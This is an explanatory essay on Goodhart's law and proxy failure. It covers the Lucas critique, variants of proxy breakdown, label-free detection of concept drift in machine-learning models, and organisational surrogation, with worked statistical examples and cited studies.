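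Goodhart's stronger evidence is that, across many countries, the measures chosen as targets seemed to fail worst. Part of this could be a selection effect. If officials pick the relationship that looks most stable, some of that stability will have been luck, so that relationship should deteriorate more than the others even if targeting has no effect. But luck alone would not make it less stable than the rejected ones. Goodhart's account is too brief to show whether the chosen relationships became less stable than the rejected ones or only deteriorated more. He also mentions the oil shock, a property boom and bust, and sharply varying interest rates as reasons to expect some decline.

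### The Lucas critique and Campbell's law

The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that economists cannot safely predict the effects of a new policy from relationships they observed under an old one. These relationships depend on people's decisions, and people decide differently when policy changes. For example, high inflation used to go with low unemployment. But if a government kept inflation high to create jobs, firms would come to expect it and adjust their hiring, and the relationship could disappear. Lucas's remedy was to model the preferences and constraints behind people's decisions, which a change of policy is less likely to alter.

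The Lucas critique fits the British episode well, because the authorities changed the rules and banks and companies responded. Goodhart considers his own law somewhat more general. Authorities that set a target also want to show they have met it, so they may change their own behaviour or overlook manipulation by the people they regulate.

Campbell's law, named after the psychologist Donald Campbell, concerns social indicators such as test scores and crime figures. It holds that the more people use such an indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the process it is supposed to monitor. The claim about distortion goes beyond Goodhart's remark, which is only about a statistical relationship. A money equation can stop being useful to economists without any harm to the economy, but a school that spends its lessons on test practice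 may teach its pupils less.

The popular version of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording from 1997. It is more absolute than Goodhart's original claim that regularities *tend* to collapse.

### Four variants, and whether they need a change in conditions

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which optimising a proxy can break its link with the goal. They call the simplest *regressional*. Anyone who selects for a high M also selects for noise, so the chosen cases are usually less good than their scores suggest. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. This happens even when conditions stay the same, and someone who knows the variances can correct for it, but the correction can go out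 of date. In the best-of-100 example, someone who kept using the old slope of 0.8 after the change would estimate the winner to be 5.9 points above average on V instead of 3.4.

In the *extremal* variant, optimisation pushes the system into a range where the old relation doesn't hold. Sometimes that relation was a simplification that worked only under ordinary conditions. In other cases, a different relation applies beyond some boundary, as when the wind exceeds what a gauge can measure. The underlying relations, such as those between rain and harvests, can stay the same, because the optimiser moves the system out of the familiar range.

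How bad this gets depends partly on how common very large errors are. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the proxy too far does nothing for the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. They prove that which form applies depends on the tail of the distribution of discrepancies between measure and goal, and that long tails make Goodhart's law more likely to hold. Intuitively, when huge errors are extremely rare, a case usually still has to do well on the goal to get a very high score. When they are more common, the highest scores may come mostly from error.

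In the *causal* variant, the regulator's own action changes the relation. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a planner who uses a model of wind speeds to decide where to build windmills. Building many in one area slows the wind enough to make the model wrong there. In the *adversarial* variant, other people with goals of their own respond to the measure. They may, for instance, find a factor that raises the proxy but was constant or unobserved when the regulator chose that proxy.

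None of the four variants therefore requires an outside change in conditions. The regressional variant can occur when nothing changes, and in the others the optimiser or the people responding to it can cause the change. An outside change can still make each variant worse or determine when it starts. The team with ten units of effort is closest to the adversarial variant, although it did not intend to undermine anyone's goal. Its incentive was the same in both periods, but raising C became worthwhile only when conditions changed.

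### Performative prediction

A prediction can also change the outcome it is about, even if nobody is rewarded for the score. Machine-learning researchers call this performative prediction. Suppose 4 per cent of a bank's borrowers default, and a model correctly predicts this. The bank then starts setting interest rates according to predicted risk, and higher rates make repayment harder. If each percentage point of predicted risk adds half a point to the default rate, a prediction of 4 per cent leads to defaults of 6 per cent:

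default rate = 4 + 0.5 × predicted rate

The bank sees that its model is too optimistic and refits it to predict 6 per cent. Defaults then rise to 7 per cent, and further refitting brings both figures closer to 8 per cent, where they settle. Comparing predictions with outcomes would then reveal no error, even though the prediction now causes half of the defaults. If each predicted percentage point added more than one point to the default rate, both figures would keep rising with each refit.

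Acting on a prediction can also make it look wrong. If doctors give extra treatment to patients whom a model rates as high-risk, and the treatment works, fewer of those patients will die than the model predicted. Someone who compared only predictions and deaths might conclude that the model had drifted, and refit it so that these patients were rated low-risk. If doctors then withdrew the extra treatment, more of these patients would die.

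### Is proxy failure inherent in pursuing goals?

In *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, John, Caldwell, McCoy and Braganza argue that the phenomena in the title share a mechanism, in which a "regulator" with a goal uses a proxy to reward or select "agents". In their opening example, the French colonial government in Hanoi paid residents a cent per rat tail in 1902. Tailless rats soon appeared in the streets, and some people began breeding rats for their tails.

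John and colleagues claim that two conditions create a pressure that pushes proxy and goal apart. The proxy must have consequences for the agents, and the system must be complex enough to offer ways of raising the proxy that are partly independent of the goal. They argue that this pressure can arise without cheating. Addictive drugs, for example, act on dopamine, which John and colleagues describe as one of the brain's proxies for value. The brain then overvalues drug-related actions, although no part of it is trying to cheat.

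Their argument also applies to drift. People design a proxy, or evolution shapes it, in a limited set of environments, but the environments it could face later are endless. Even random change should therefore tend to weaken the link between the proxy and the goal. Optimisation makes this more likely because it searches for circumstances in which the proxy is easy to raise. In Hanoi, for example, rat farms began to distort the count only after the government started paying for tails.

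The theory allows for some proxies to remain useful. Some signals are hard to fake because they depend directly on the goal, and a regulator under pressure of its own has reason to correct a bad measure. One author told the University of Bonn (2023) that a firm whose performance indicators led it to make unusable products would not survive in a competitive market. These exceptions make the theory more plausible but harder to test, because any proxy's failure can be attributed to strong pressure and any proxy's survival to something that counteracted it. A real test would have to measure both the pressure and whatever counteracts it in advance. John and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet rigorously tested their hypothesis that complexity makes failure more likely.

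The journal published the article with about twenty commentaries. One objects that proxy failure in academia has gone well beyond what the theory describes, with different groups reinforcing each other's failures, outsiders exploiting the proxies, and some proxies destroying the goal itself. Institutions often adopt metrics because personal judgement can be unjust, but another commentary argues that this exchanges one form of corruption for another. In practice, then, a failing proxy may still be better than the judgement it replaced.

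### Telling drift from gaming

If a link breaks when conditions change and before anyone rewards the measure, as with the British money equations, gaming is an unlikely cause. Comparing places that reward people for the proxy with places that only record it can also help identify the cause. An outside change that affects the measurement directly should appear in both, while gaming should appear mainly where there is a reward. For instance, home COVID-19 tests would lower official case counts whether or not officials earned a bonus for low numbers.

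This comparison can mislead when the reward and the change in conditions cause the harm together. Suppose some branches of a company pay bonuses for M, while staff in the other branches always work on V. After C becomes easy to raise, M and V still both rise by 10 in the branches without bonuses, but in the branches with bonuses M rises by 20 and V doesn't rise at all. A manager might blame the bonuses alone, although the same bonuses did no harm before the change. The comparison also wouldn't show whether the staff meant to cheat or thought they were working better.

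School tests in Texas allow a related comparison. In the 1990s, pupils had to pass the state's own test, the Texas Assessment of Academic Skills (TAAS), to graduate from high school, and the scores affected evaluations of teachers and principals and sometimes their pay. Samples of pupils also took the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test with no such consequences. In *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?*, Klein, Hamilton and colleagues (2000) used NAEP as an anchor measure and expressed the gains on both tests in standard deviations.

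Between 1994 and 1998, fourth-grade reading scores on the national test rose by 0.13 standard deviations for white pupils and 0.15 for pupils of colour. Scores on the state test rose by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations, and black and Hispanic pupils gained more than white pupils. The gap between black and white pupils widened slightly on the national test but shrank on the state test, where by 1998 it was about half as large as on the national test.

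Klein and colleagues say they do not know why the results differed, but they consider narrow test preparation a plausible explanation. Texas released the questions after each test, and the next year's test looked much the same. Familiarity with the format would then be C, raising scores on the state test without a matching gain in reading. There were also documented cases of cheating in Texas. Changing pupils' answers is clearly gaming, but practising old questions is harder to classify because a teacher may sincerely believe it helps children learn to read.

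The study compares a rewarded test with an unrewarded one in the same state, so it cannot fully separate the effect of the rewards from other differences between the tests. The two tests may cover different skills. Pupils may also have tried less hard on the test that didn't count, but this would distort the comparison of gains only if their effort changed over time. A stronger design would give the same state test in some schools where nothing depended on it.

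Klein and colleagues also gave three other tests to about 2,000 fifth graders in 20 Texas schools. Individual pupils' scores on the state test correlated with their scores on the other tests at between 0.42 and 0.53. When scores were averaged by school, these correlations were only between −0.07 and 0.21, although the three other tests correlated with one another at 0.71 or more. This is what one would expect if some schools prepared pupils for the state test more intensively than others. But the schools came from one part of Texas and were not a representative sample, and Klein and colleagues were reluctant to generalise.

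Other evidence suggests that Texas pupils really were learning more. Education Week (2000) reported a 1998 analysis by David Grissmer, who worked at the RAND Corporation, as Klein did. Texas and North Carolina had the largest average gains in the country on seven national tests between 1990 and 1996. Grissmer and other RAND colleagues also praised Texas's gains on the national test in a 2000 study, which Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* contrasted with the one by Klein and colleagues. The two studies used different data and methods, but they disagree only in part. Klein and colleagues also found that fourth-grade maths scores on the national test rose by 0.25 to 0.43 standard deviations between 1992 and 1996, substantially more than in the country as a whole. Gains on the state test over an overlapping period were larger still, and in fourth-grade reading, less than half of the gain on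 the state test also appeared on the national one. Texas pupils could therefore have made real progress while the state test exaggerated it.

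## Why does the proxy itself give no warning?

Klein and colleagues could tell that the Texas state test exaggerated pupils' progress because they had a second test to compare it with. The state scores alone would have looked the same if pupils had learned everything those scores implied. A small example shows how little anyone can learn about such a problem from the proxy's readings alone.

### Two worlds with the same records

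Suppose a company asks 1,000 customers whether they are satisfied, and 900 say yes. If 5 per cent of those yeses are wrong, 855 of the 900 are satisfied. If 30 per cent are wrong, perhaps because the company now sends the survey before the product has had time to break, only 630 are satisfied. The company's records are the same in both cases, down to each customer's answer.

Any test an analyst applies to these records will raise an alarm equally often in both worlds. If it raises a false alarm 5 per cent of the time when few yeses are wrong, it will also raise an alarm only 5 per cent of the time when many are. If the analyst makes the test sensitive enough to detect the problem 80 per cent of the time, it will also raise a false alarm 80 per cent of the time when few yeses are wrong.

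Information from outside the records would help, but a larger survey wouldn't. If you carefully interviewed 50 of the customers who answered yes, you would find two or three wrong answers on average in the good world and 15 in the bad one.

The argument only works if the records match exactly, and they often won't. For example, customers who answer too early might skip more questions, and an analyst could notice that. So a proxy's readings may give some warning of drift, but they aren't guaranteed to.

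### Real and virtual drift

In machine learning, a model predicts an outcome Y, the label, from inputs X. The joint distribution of the two has two parts:

P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y | X)

Virtual drift is a change in P(X), how common each kind of input is, and real drift is a change in P(Y | X), how likely each outcome is for a given input. In the survey, X is the customer's answer and Y is their actual satisfaction. The share of yeses is 90 per cent in both worlds, so there is no virtual drift. But the chance that a customer who answers yes is satisfied falls from 95 to 70 per cent, which is real drift.

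Tan, Shih and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels*, add "mixture drift", in which both the inputs and their link to the outcome change. They point out that without labels an analyst can detect only virtual drift and mixture drift. But mixture drift triggers an alarm only through the change in the inputs, so the same alarm would sound if the link to the outcome had held.

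An experiment on 1.37 million loans from Lending Club, an American online lender, illustrates both points. In *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, Solozobov (2026) trained a simple model on loans from 2008 to predict default. Four monitors then tracked the borrowers' characteristics, the model's scores and its confidence from 2009 to 2018. When Solozobov reversed the recorded outcomes of up to 25 per cent of loans, none of the four readings changed. They couldn't have, because the monitors don't use outcomes, and Solozobov presents the result as a check on the set-up rather than a discovery.

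In another part of the experiment, Solozobov added random noise to the borrowers' data, first with the outcomes unchanged and then with up to 20 per cent of them reversed. The monitors gave identical readings in both cases. A lender relying on these readings could not have told whether only the borrowers had changed or whether what makes them default had changed too.

Lending Club's borrowers changed so much over the decade that all four monitoring readings exceeded their alarm thresholds every year from 2012, before Solozobov changed anything. Solozobov also cites work by Eck and colleagues on supply-chain models in which every test for a change in the inputs was highly significant, but none of the changes mattered in practice. Monitoring inputs can therefore raise many alarms about harmless changes while missing a harmful one.

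Most monitoring tracks inputs and outputs. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 academic and industry sources and found only two that monitored the relation between inputs and outcomes. Fifteen of the sources reported difficulty getting the true outcomes.

### Assumptions that link inputs to outcomes

Unlabelled data can reveal more if the analyst assumes something about how the world has changed. The two most common assumptions are covariate shift and label shift. Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes while the distribution of outcomes for each input, P(Y | X), stays the same. Under label shift, outcomes become more or less common while the distribution of inputs for each outcome, P(X | Y), stays the same.

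Suppose that when the company validated its survey, 855 of the 900 customers who answered yes were satisfied, as were 45 of the 100 who answered no. In total, 900 customers were satisfied and 90 answers were wrong. In a later survey of 1,000 customers, only 800 answer yes, and the company has no interviews to check the answers against.

Under covariate shift, the satisfaction rate for each answer is unchanged. It is 95 per cent among customers who answer yes and 45 per cent among those who answer no, so 0.95 × 800 + 0.45 × 200 = 850 customers are satisfied.

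Under label shift, satisfied and dissatisfied customers each answer yes at the same rate as before. At validation, those rates were 95 per cent for satisfied customers and 45 per cent for dissatisfied ones. If 800 of 1,000 customers now answer yes, and S is the number who are satisfied, then 0.95 × S + 0.45 × (1,000 − S) = 800, which gives S = 700.

| | Yes answers | Satisfied customers | Wrong answers |
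|---|---|---|---|
| At validation | 900 | 900 | 90 |
| Later, under covariate shift | 800 | 850 | 130 |
| Later, under label shift | 800 | 700 | 170 |

The analyst can get the last column by reweighting the old data. Under covariate shift, each old yes gets a weight of 800/900 and each old no a weight of 200/100, so the 45 wrong yeses become 40 and the 45 wrong noes become 90. Under label shift, each satisfied customer gets a weight of 700/900 and each dissatisfied one a weight of 300/100, so the wrong yeses become 135 and the wrong noes become 35.

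The same records are therefore consistent with either a small or a large fall in satisfaction. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove more generally that an analyst can work out a model's accuracy on new, unlabelled data only if the assumptions and the data together leave a single possible P(Y | X). A method that gives the right answer under covariate shift will give a wrong one under label shift, and an analyst cannot tell from the unlabelled data which has happened.

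Knowing what causes what can help us choose between the two assumptions. Satisfaction affects how people answer a survey, so label shift is the more natural assumption here. But neither assumption would have let us detect the case in which 30 per cent of the yeses were wrong, because both rule it out in advance. With 900 yeses again, both calculations give 900 satisfied customers and 90 wrong answers, the same as at validation.

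A weaker assumption would be safer but would give a less precise answer. *Factorizable Joint Shift Revisited* (Tasche, 2026) studies a change that amounts to a label shift followed by a covariate shift. This seems more realistic than either alone, but without further constraints the new inputs do not determine a single answer. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that methods for estimating performance without labels commonly assume that P(Y | X) has not changed. These methods can still be useful. The one Garg and colleagues developed, which uses the model's confidence, was two to four times as accurate as earlier methods on a range of changed datasets, but they also proved that it must fail on some other kinds of change.

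### How much can the inputs reveal?

Sanderink (2026), in *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector*, puts a number on the limit. The result concerns detectors that use only scores computed from a model's inputs, and it measures them by balanced accuracy, the average of how often they are right when nothing has changed and how often they are right when something has. Guessing gives 0.5. The bound is:

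best balanced accuracy ≤ ½ × (1 + δ)

Here δ is the total variation distance between the input distributions before and after the change, which is the largest change in the probability of any event observable in the inputs. It is 0 when the two distributions are identical, in which case no detector can do better than guessing, and 1 when they don't overlap, in which case the bound allows perfect detection.

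Suppose each customer's chance of answering yes to the survey falls from 90 to 85 per cent. For a single customer, δ is 0.05, so the best possible balanced accuracy is 0.525. With 1,000 independent customers, δ is close to 1, and a simple rule that raises an alarm at 877 yeses or fewer is right about 99 per cent of the time. More data therefore makes a change in the inputs much easier to detect. But if the chance of a yes hasn't changed, δ is 0 for any number of customers. Sanderink notes that the bound also covers monitors that accumulate evidence over many dates, so monitoring for longer doesn't help either.

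Sanderink tested this on images and on shares. One model predicted how wrong another would be on each image, and Sanderink combined these predictions over 10,000 images. The combined score detected corrupted images well, with a c-statistic of 0.955. When the images stayed the same and only the correct labels changed, the c-statistic was exactly 0.5, which is chance level. For a model that ranked American shares, a similar score was barely better than chance, at about 0.55, at identifying days when the ranking failed. An index based mainly on how earlier rankings had turned out reached 0.72. The share results come from historical simulations with at most 100 companies, so they are weak evidence about other markets. The bound is a mathematical result, and Sanderink says the basic impossibility was already known.

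A monitor can also fall short of the best performance the bound allows, because a summary may discard a change that the full data contain. If a company tracks only the average of two ratings, it will miss a change from 6 and 8 to 9 and 5. *Conformal Blindness* (Hallberg Szabadváry, 2026) constructs an example for a standard method that reduces each observation to a score for how well it fits expectations. The averages of two related variables could shift greatly without changing the distribution of the scores, so the method gave no warning.

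Someone who can't detect a change might try to be cautious instead. Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, show that caution has a drawback. They study classifiers that return several plausible answers when unsure, such as a list of possible diagnoses. The list should include the true diagnosis in, say, 90 per cent of the cases of each disease, and each disease has its own threshold for getting onto the list.

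Their proof uses two worlds with the same past labelled data and the same current unlabelled inputs. In a clinic, for example, a disease might occur only in patients with typical scans in the first world, but also in patients with unusual scans in the second. The classifier scores unusual scans as a poor match for the disease, so catching those patients requires a looser threshold. A rule that uses no new labels must treat the two worlds alike, so if it is loose enough for the second world, it will put the disease on too many lists in the first. More unlabelled scans cannot fix this, because they show how common unusual scans are but not which of those patients have the disease.

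Han and colleagues' result applies when the relation between inputs and outcomes could have changed in any way. They accept that methods that don't use labels can work under covariate shift, label shift or some other limit on the change. In practice, the dispute is therefore usually over whether such a limit is believable in a particular case.

### When the outcomes arrive late

Labels would resolve the ambiguity, but they often arrive long after the decision. *A Survey on Semi-Supervised Learning for Delayed Partially Labelled Data Streams* (Gomes, Grzenda and colleagues, 2021) calls the time between a case and its label the verification latency, and treats it as infinite when the label never arrives. Solozobov puts the delay at 30 to 180 days for fraud and 12 to 36 months for consumer credit.

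Oda (2026), in *What Changed?*, measured how such a delay affects detection. Oda's monitor compares recent data with older data, checking separately for a change in the inputs (virtual drift) and a change in how outcomes depend on them (real drift). In simulated data streams, it detected real drift 1,300 samples after the change when labels came immediately, 2,300 samples after when labels were delayed by 1,000 samples, and 3,300 after when they were delayed by 2,000. The delays did not affect detection of virtual drift, because it needs no labels. A detector that monitored only inputs found a change in the inputs within 1,000 samples but missed every case of pure real drift in Oda's tests.

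The delay in the labels adds to the time the monitor already needs. If the same figures held for a lender that makes 1,000 loans a month and learns each outcome after 24 months, the lender would detect real drift after a little over 25 months. By then it would have made about 25,300 loans using the outdated model. For real lenders, the earliest outcomes are also not a fair sample, because a borrower can default in the third month but may take years to repay in full.

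Even after the labels arrive, a rise in errors doesn't prove real drift. In the covariate-shift example, wrong answers rose from 90 to 130 because more customers gave the less reliable answer, although each answer meant the same as before. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2023), in *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift*, warn that a model's errors are loosely connected to real drift and that the connection depends on the model. In Oda's tests, detectors that tracked only errors raised alarms when the inputs had changed but their relation to the outcome hadn't.

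### How many comparisons does it take?

Even a prompt anchor measure may not settle the matter quickly. Suppose a company compares its proxy with the target once a quarter, and the true correlation between them falls from 0.8 to 0.6. Correlations calculated from small samples vary a lot, and their distribution is skewed, which makes them awkward to compare. Statisticians therefore usually convert each correlation r with the Fisher transformation:

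z = ½ × ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

The Fisher z-transform of a sample correlation is approximately normal, with a variance of 1/(n − 3) for n independent pairs of readings. Correlations of 0.8 and 0.6 give z values of 1.099 and 0.693, a difference of 0.405. With n pairs in each period, this difference has a standard error of √(2/(n − 3)).

A two-sided test at the 5 per cent level requires a difference of 1.96 standard errors. To have an 80 per cent chance of passing that mark, the true difference must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in total. The required number of pairs in each period is then:

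n = 3 + 2 × (2.80 / 0.405)² ≈ 99

That is nearly 25 years of quarterly figures before the change and nearly 25 years after it. With five years on each side, the company would have only about a 22 per cent chance of detecting the fall. Even if it knew the original correlation exactly, it would need about 51 quarters of new data, or nearly 13 years. The same test produced the inconclusive result for Alaskan tree rings, where the correlation with temperature halved.

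Larger falls take far fewer pairs to detect. Detecting a drop in correlation from 0.8 to 0.7 takes 297 pairs in each period, while detecting a complete loss takes only about 16, or four years of quarterly figures. Monthly readings would cut the time to a third if each month were independent of the last, but neighbouring months are usually similar, so each one adds less information. If the target can be measured for each case, it is much faster to compare many separate cases, such as 99 customers interviewed in the same month.

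A change in offset can also be much easier to detect than a weakened link. In the model M = V + C + noise, the gap between M and V had a standard deviation of 1 at validation. If the average of C rose by 4, someone who could measure V would notice within a few readings. The long waits apply when the link has weakened without shifting the average.

### Averages and missing outcomes

A company with plenty of outcomes can still miss drift if it looks only at their average. Suppose 850 of the 900 yeses come from customers in cities and 50 from customers in the countryside, and at first 5 per cent are wrong in each group, or about 45 in all. Later, 2 per cent of the city yeses and 56 per cent of the rural ones are wrong, which is 17 plus 28, or 45 again. The overall error rate is still 5 per cent, even though a yes from a rural customer is now wrong more often than right. In experiments on recognising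 actions and images, Han and colleagues found that prediction sets could likewise perform well on average but fail severely on particular classes.

Outcomes can also be missing for the cases that matter. Naveed and colleagues list selectively observed labels among the obstacles to monitoring. A lender learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. Suppose it uses a score to approve 600 of 1,000 applicants. Of those approved, 5 per cent default, and 40 per cent of the 400 rejected would have defaulted. Conditions then change so that only 10 per cent of the rejected applicants would default. The lender's records still show a default rate of 5 per cent. But by using the score, it now rejects 360 people who would have repaid, up from 240, and prevents 40 defaults, down from 160. The Lending Club data have the same gap because they cover only approved loans.

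Selection can create the appearance of drift as well as hide it. Suppose a company validates a hiring test on all applicants and finds a correlation of 0.8 with later performance. It then hires only the top half by test score and repeats the check on them. If test scores and performance are normally distributed, the correlation among those hired will be about 0.63. The test works exactly as before, but the correlation is lower because the people hired differ less in their scores. This drop is almost as large as the one that took 99 pairs to detect, so a company could wait decades for a significant result and then mistake it for drift.

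### Proxies that agree with each other

People who distrust one proxy often look at several, but this helps only if the proxies have different weaknesses. Suppose two proxies both equal V + C plus their own independent noise. As before, the variances are 4 for V, 0.25 for C and 0.75 for each noise term, so the proxies have a correlation of 4.25/5, or 0.85. When the variance of C rises to 4, each proxy's correlation with the target falls from 0.89 to 0.68, but their correlation with each other rises to 8/8.75, or 0.91. Someone who took their agreement as a sign of quality would conclude that both had improved.

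Adding more proxies of the same kind barely helps. The average of a hundred of them would have a correlation of only 0.71 with the target, because they all contain C. Similarly, Solozobov notes that monitors that raise an alarm when several models disagree will miss a decline if all the models get worse in the same way. By contrast, the online survey and the wastewater samples that exposed the decline of the official COVID-19 counts shared few sources of error, so their agreement was much better evidence.

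### A moving baseline

Slow drift can escape notice even when someone measures it accurately. Suppose a company checks its survey against interviews, and the share of correct answers falls by 0.5 percentage points a month. The company sets an alarm for any fall of 3 points from one quarter to the next. Each quarter's fall is only 1.5 points, so without random error the alarm never sounds, even though the share has fallen 12 points after two years. This happens because each quarter is compared with the previous one, which already includes the earlier losses.

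Lowering the threshold to 1 point would catch the fall in principle, but small differences are hard to separate from chance. Detecting a fall from 95 to 93.5 per cent between neighbouring quarters with 80 per cent power takes about 3,800 interviews in each quarter. Detecting the full two-year fall, from 95 to 83 per cent, takes only about 100 interviews at the start and 100 at the end.

Researchers call a slow, continuous change of this kind incremental drift. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) describes it as relevant but focuses on abrupt drift and on gradual drift with a definite start and end. A detector could do well on such tests and still miss a steady decline.

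Comparing every quarter with the original validation would have revealed a 3-point loss after six months. But a fixed baseline becomes less useful as harmless changes accumulate. Solozobov compared every year of Lending Club data with 2008. Once all four monitors had passed their thresholds in 2012, the combined alarm was at its maximum, so further deterioration, even in the inputs, could not raise it.

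## Why do organisations go on trusting a measure that no longer works?

Some measures show signs of wearing out. When an organisation scores its staff or branches for long enough, the scores often become so alike that the measure no longer separates good performers from bad ones. In 1994 Meyer and Gupta described this as measures "running down" and called the result the performance paradox, meaning a weak correlation between performance and the indicators that should reflect it.

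People generally improve whatever their organisation measures, sometimes without improving the performance behind it. Meyer (2003) points out in *The running down of performance measures* that differences in measured performance usually shrink whether or not the underlying performance improves. A manager who sees the scores converge therefore can't tell from that alone whether performance has improved. The manager also can't yet check the scores against the performance the company wants, such as future cash flow, because it hasn't happened.

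### Four ways a measure runs down

Meyer and Gupta named four processes, which van Thiel and Leeuw (2002), in *The Performance Paradox in the Public Sector*, apply to government agencies.

In *positive learning*, people improve at the work until few poor performers are left to identify. Suppose each case in the model M = V + C + noise is a hospital ward, with the original variances of 4, 0.25 and 0.75. If the weaker wards catch up and the variance of V falls to 0.25, the correlation between M and V drops from 0.89 to 0.45. The higher-scoring of two wards is then the better one about 65 per cent of the time, down from 85. This happens without any cheating, and the average score still reflects the improvement correctly. But continuing to pay bonuses for the highest scores would do harm, because differences in V now account for a fifth of the variation in scores, down from four-fifths.

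*Selection* narrows the differences by replacing poor performers with better ones. The indicator then correlates less with performance among those who remain, as the hiring test did among the people hired.

*Perverse learning* means that people learn what an indicator covers and work only on that. Van Thiel and Leeuw give the example of Britain's National Health Service, which agreed that no patient should spend more than two years on the waiting list for an operation. Average recorded waits fell, but waits were counted only from the first hospital consultation, and hospitals had postponed those consultations. A patient who used to wait 3 months for a consultation and then 24 for the operation might now wait 9 months and then 18. The recorded wait would fall by a quarter, but the total wait would still be 27 months.

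*Suppression* occurs when an organisation ignores differences in performance. Van Thiel and Leeuw link it to agencies that put all their effort into satisfying whoever monitors them, so that appearing efficient matters more than being efficient. The logistics command of the Dutch armed forces comes close to this. Mol found that most of its indicators described internal management rather than its main work, probably because such indicators were easier to develop. Even carefully prepared reports could therefore miss differences in how well units did that work.

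A measure can also lose its value because of changes outside the organisation. The Dutch police were solving a smaller percentage of crimes, even though they were arresting more offenders and courts were punishing more of them. Wiebrens and Essers, whose analysis van Thiel and Leeuw describe, attributed the gap partly to changes in crime. The police were catching more people who had committed crimes together, such as vandalism. Arresting 100 people who each committed one crime alone solves 100 crimes, but arresting 120 people who committed one crime per group of three solves only 40. Crime had also become more violent, but the indicator gave serious crimes no more weight than minor ones.

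### Mistaking the measure for the goal

Managers may go on trusting a measure that no longer works because they have stopped thinking of it as a measure. Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012), in *Lost in Translation*, call this surrogation, which means acting as though the measure were the thing it represents. For instance, a company might track customer satisfaction with a survey, and its managers might come to regard a high score as satisfaction itself. They would then have no reason to ask whether the survey still measures satisfaction.

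Choi and colleagues explain surrogation as a case of attribute substitution, in which people answer a hard question, such as "Are our customers satisfied?", by answering an easier one, such as "What was the score?" They predicted that surrogation would be most common when managers' pay depended on a single measure of a strategy, and less common when it depended on several measures of it. Two experiments supported both predictions. Managers paid on several measures are presumably more likely to remember that none of them is the goal.

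People who earn a bonus for a high score have a reason to pursue it, whatever they think of the measure. Van Thiel and Leeuw report that some Belgian welfare services skipped difficult clients. The staff may have forgotten whom their service exists to help, or they may have known and wanted good figures anyway. The difference matters for drift because staff who know that the figures are misleading could say so if their incentives changed, while staff who surrogate, or mistake the measure for the goal, could not.

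An experiment shows how hard it is to separate the two. Akinyele (2019), in *The Effects of Incentive Systems and Organizational Culture on Strategy Surrogation*, asked 80 online workers to imagine running a city's water treatment plant. They chose among nine ways of cutting costs, all of which kept water quality within the acceptable range but could harm it. Half received a fixed payment, and the other half received a fifth of the savings in an experimental currency. On a scale where a higher number counted as more surrogation, the average choice was 4.56 with fixed pay and 6.98 with performance pay, about one standard deviation higher. Telling participants that the city council was rigid or flexible about savings made no significant difference.

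Pay had a large effect on participants' choices, but it may not have changed what they believed. Participants on performance pay earned more by choosing larger savings, so someone who fully understood the risk to the water could have made the same choice. A cleaner test would be to remove the bonus afterwards and check whether people still treated the savings as the plant's goal.

Choi and colleagues found that surrogation persisted when they removed the incentive, which self-interest alone would not explain. Black, Meservy and colleagues later found surrogation among people who received a measure but earned nothing extra for it. Bentley (2019) proposed a reason why pay makes surrogation worse. People who have distorted their decisions to raise a measure may come to believe more strongly that it drives the outcome, because that belief makes their earlier decisions seem consistent. If so,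 years of working towards a measure would strengthen people's trust in it whether or not it still worked.

People seem less likely to surrogate when they have helped choose the strategy behind a measure. *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems* reports this effect for people who helped select the strategy, but not for those who discussed it without a say in the choice. Managers move on, however, so a measure that has been in use for ten years may now be used by people who never chose the strategy it represents, and who are therefore the most likely to surrogate.

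### Success and persistence

Past success can also make people slow to respond when conditions change. The United States deregulated its airlines in 1978 and its trucking industry in 1980, which led to much freer competition over prices and routes. Audia, Locke and Smith (2000) studied firms in both industries over ten years and found that the more successful firms had been, the more they persisted with their old strategies after the change. This persistence led to worse performance. The same pattern appeared in a laboratory task, where participants who had done well were more satisfied, were more confident that their strategy was right, and sought less information from critics.

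The firms' accounts may have been accurate. Profits earned under regulation showed that a strategy worked under regulation, but the inference that it would keep working went out of date. The study is therefore indirect evidence about drifting measures. Its finding about critics is still closely relevant, because critics are often the people who know that a good figure no longer means what it used to.

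### When two indicators disagree

An organisation sometimes gets a warning when a second indicator contradicts the first. In 2004 an interviewer asked Disney's chief executive, Michael Eisner, why the company's flagging share price and unhappy board members didn't call for a change of leadership, as similar troubles had in 1984. Eisner replied that Disney's balance sheet and cash flow had never been stronger.

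In *Reluctant to change*, Audia and Brion (2006) quote this exchange and test two theories of how people respond to such disagreements. The first is that people attend to whatever is going wrong, so once the main measure looks good they turn to a less important one that looks bad. The second is that people protect their self-image by attending to whichever measure makes them look competent.

In the first of their two studies, 89 students played the manager of a radio station. The instructions described audience share as the most critical indicator and the time listeners spent tuned in as a less important one. Over four years, audience share had either fallen from 5 per cent to 1 or risen to 9, and listening time had either fallen from 10 hours a week to 2 or risen to 18. Each student then decided how much of the programme schedule to change.

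| Audience share (main) | Listening time (secondary) | Average share of schedule changed |
|---|---|---|
| Fell | Fell | 56% |
| Fell | Rose | 38% |
| Rose | Fell | 31% |
| Rose | Rose | 21% |

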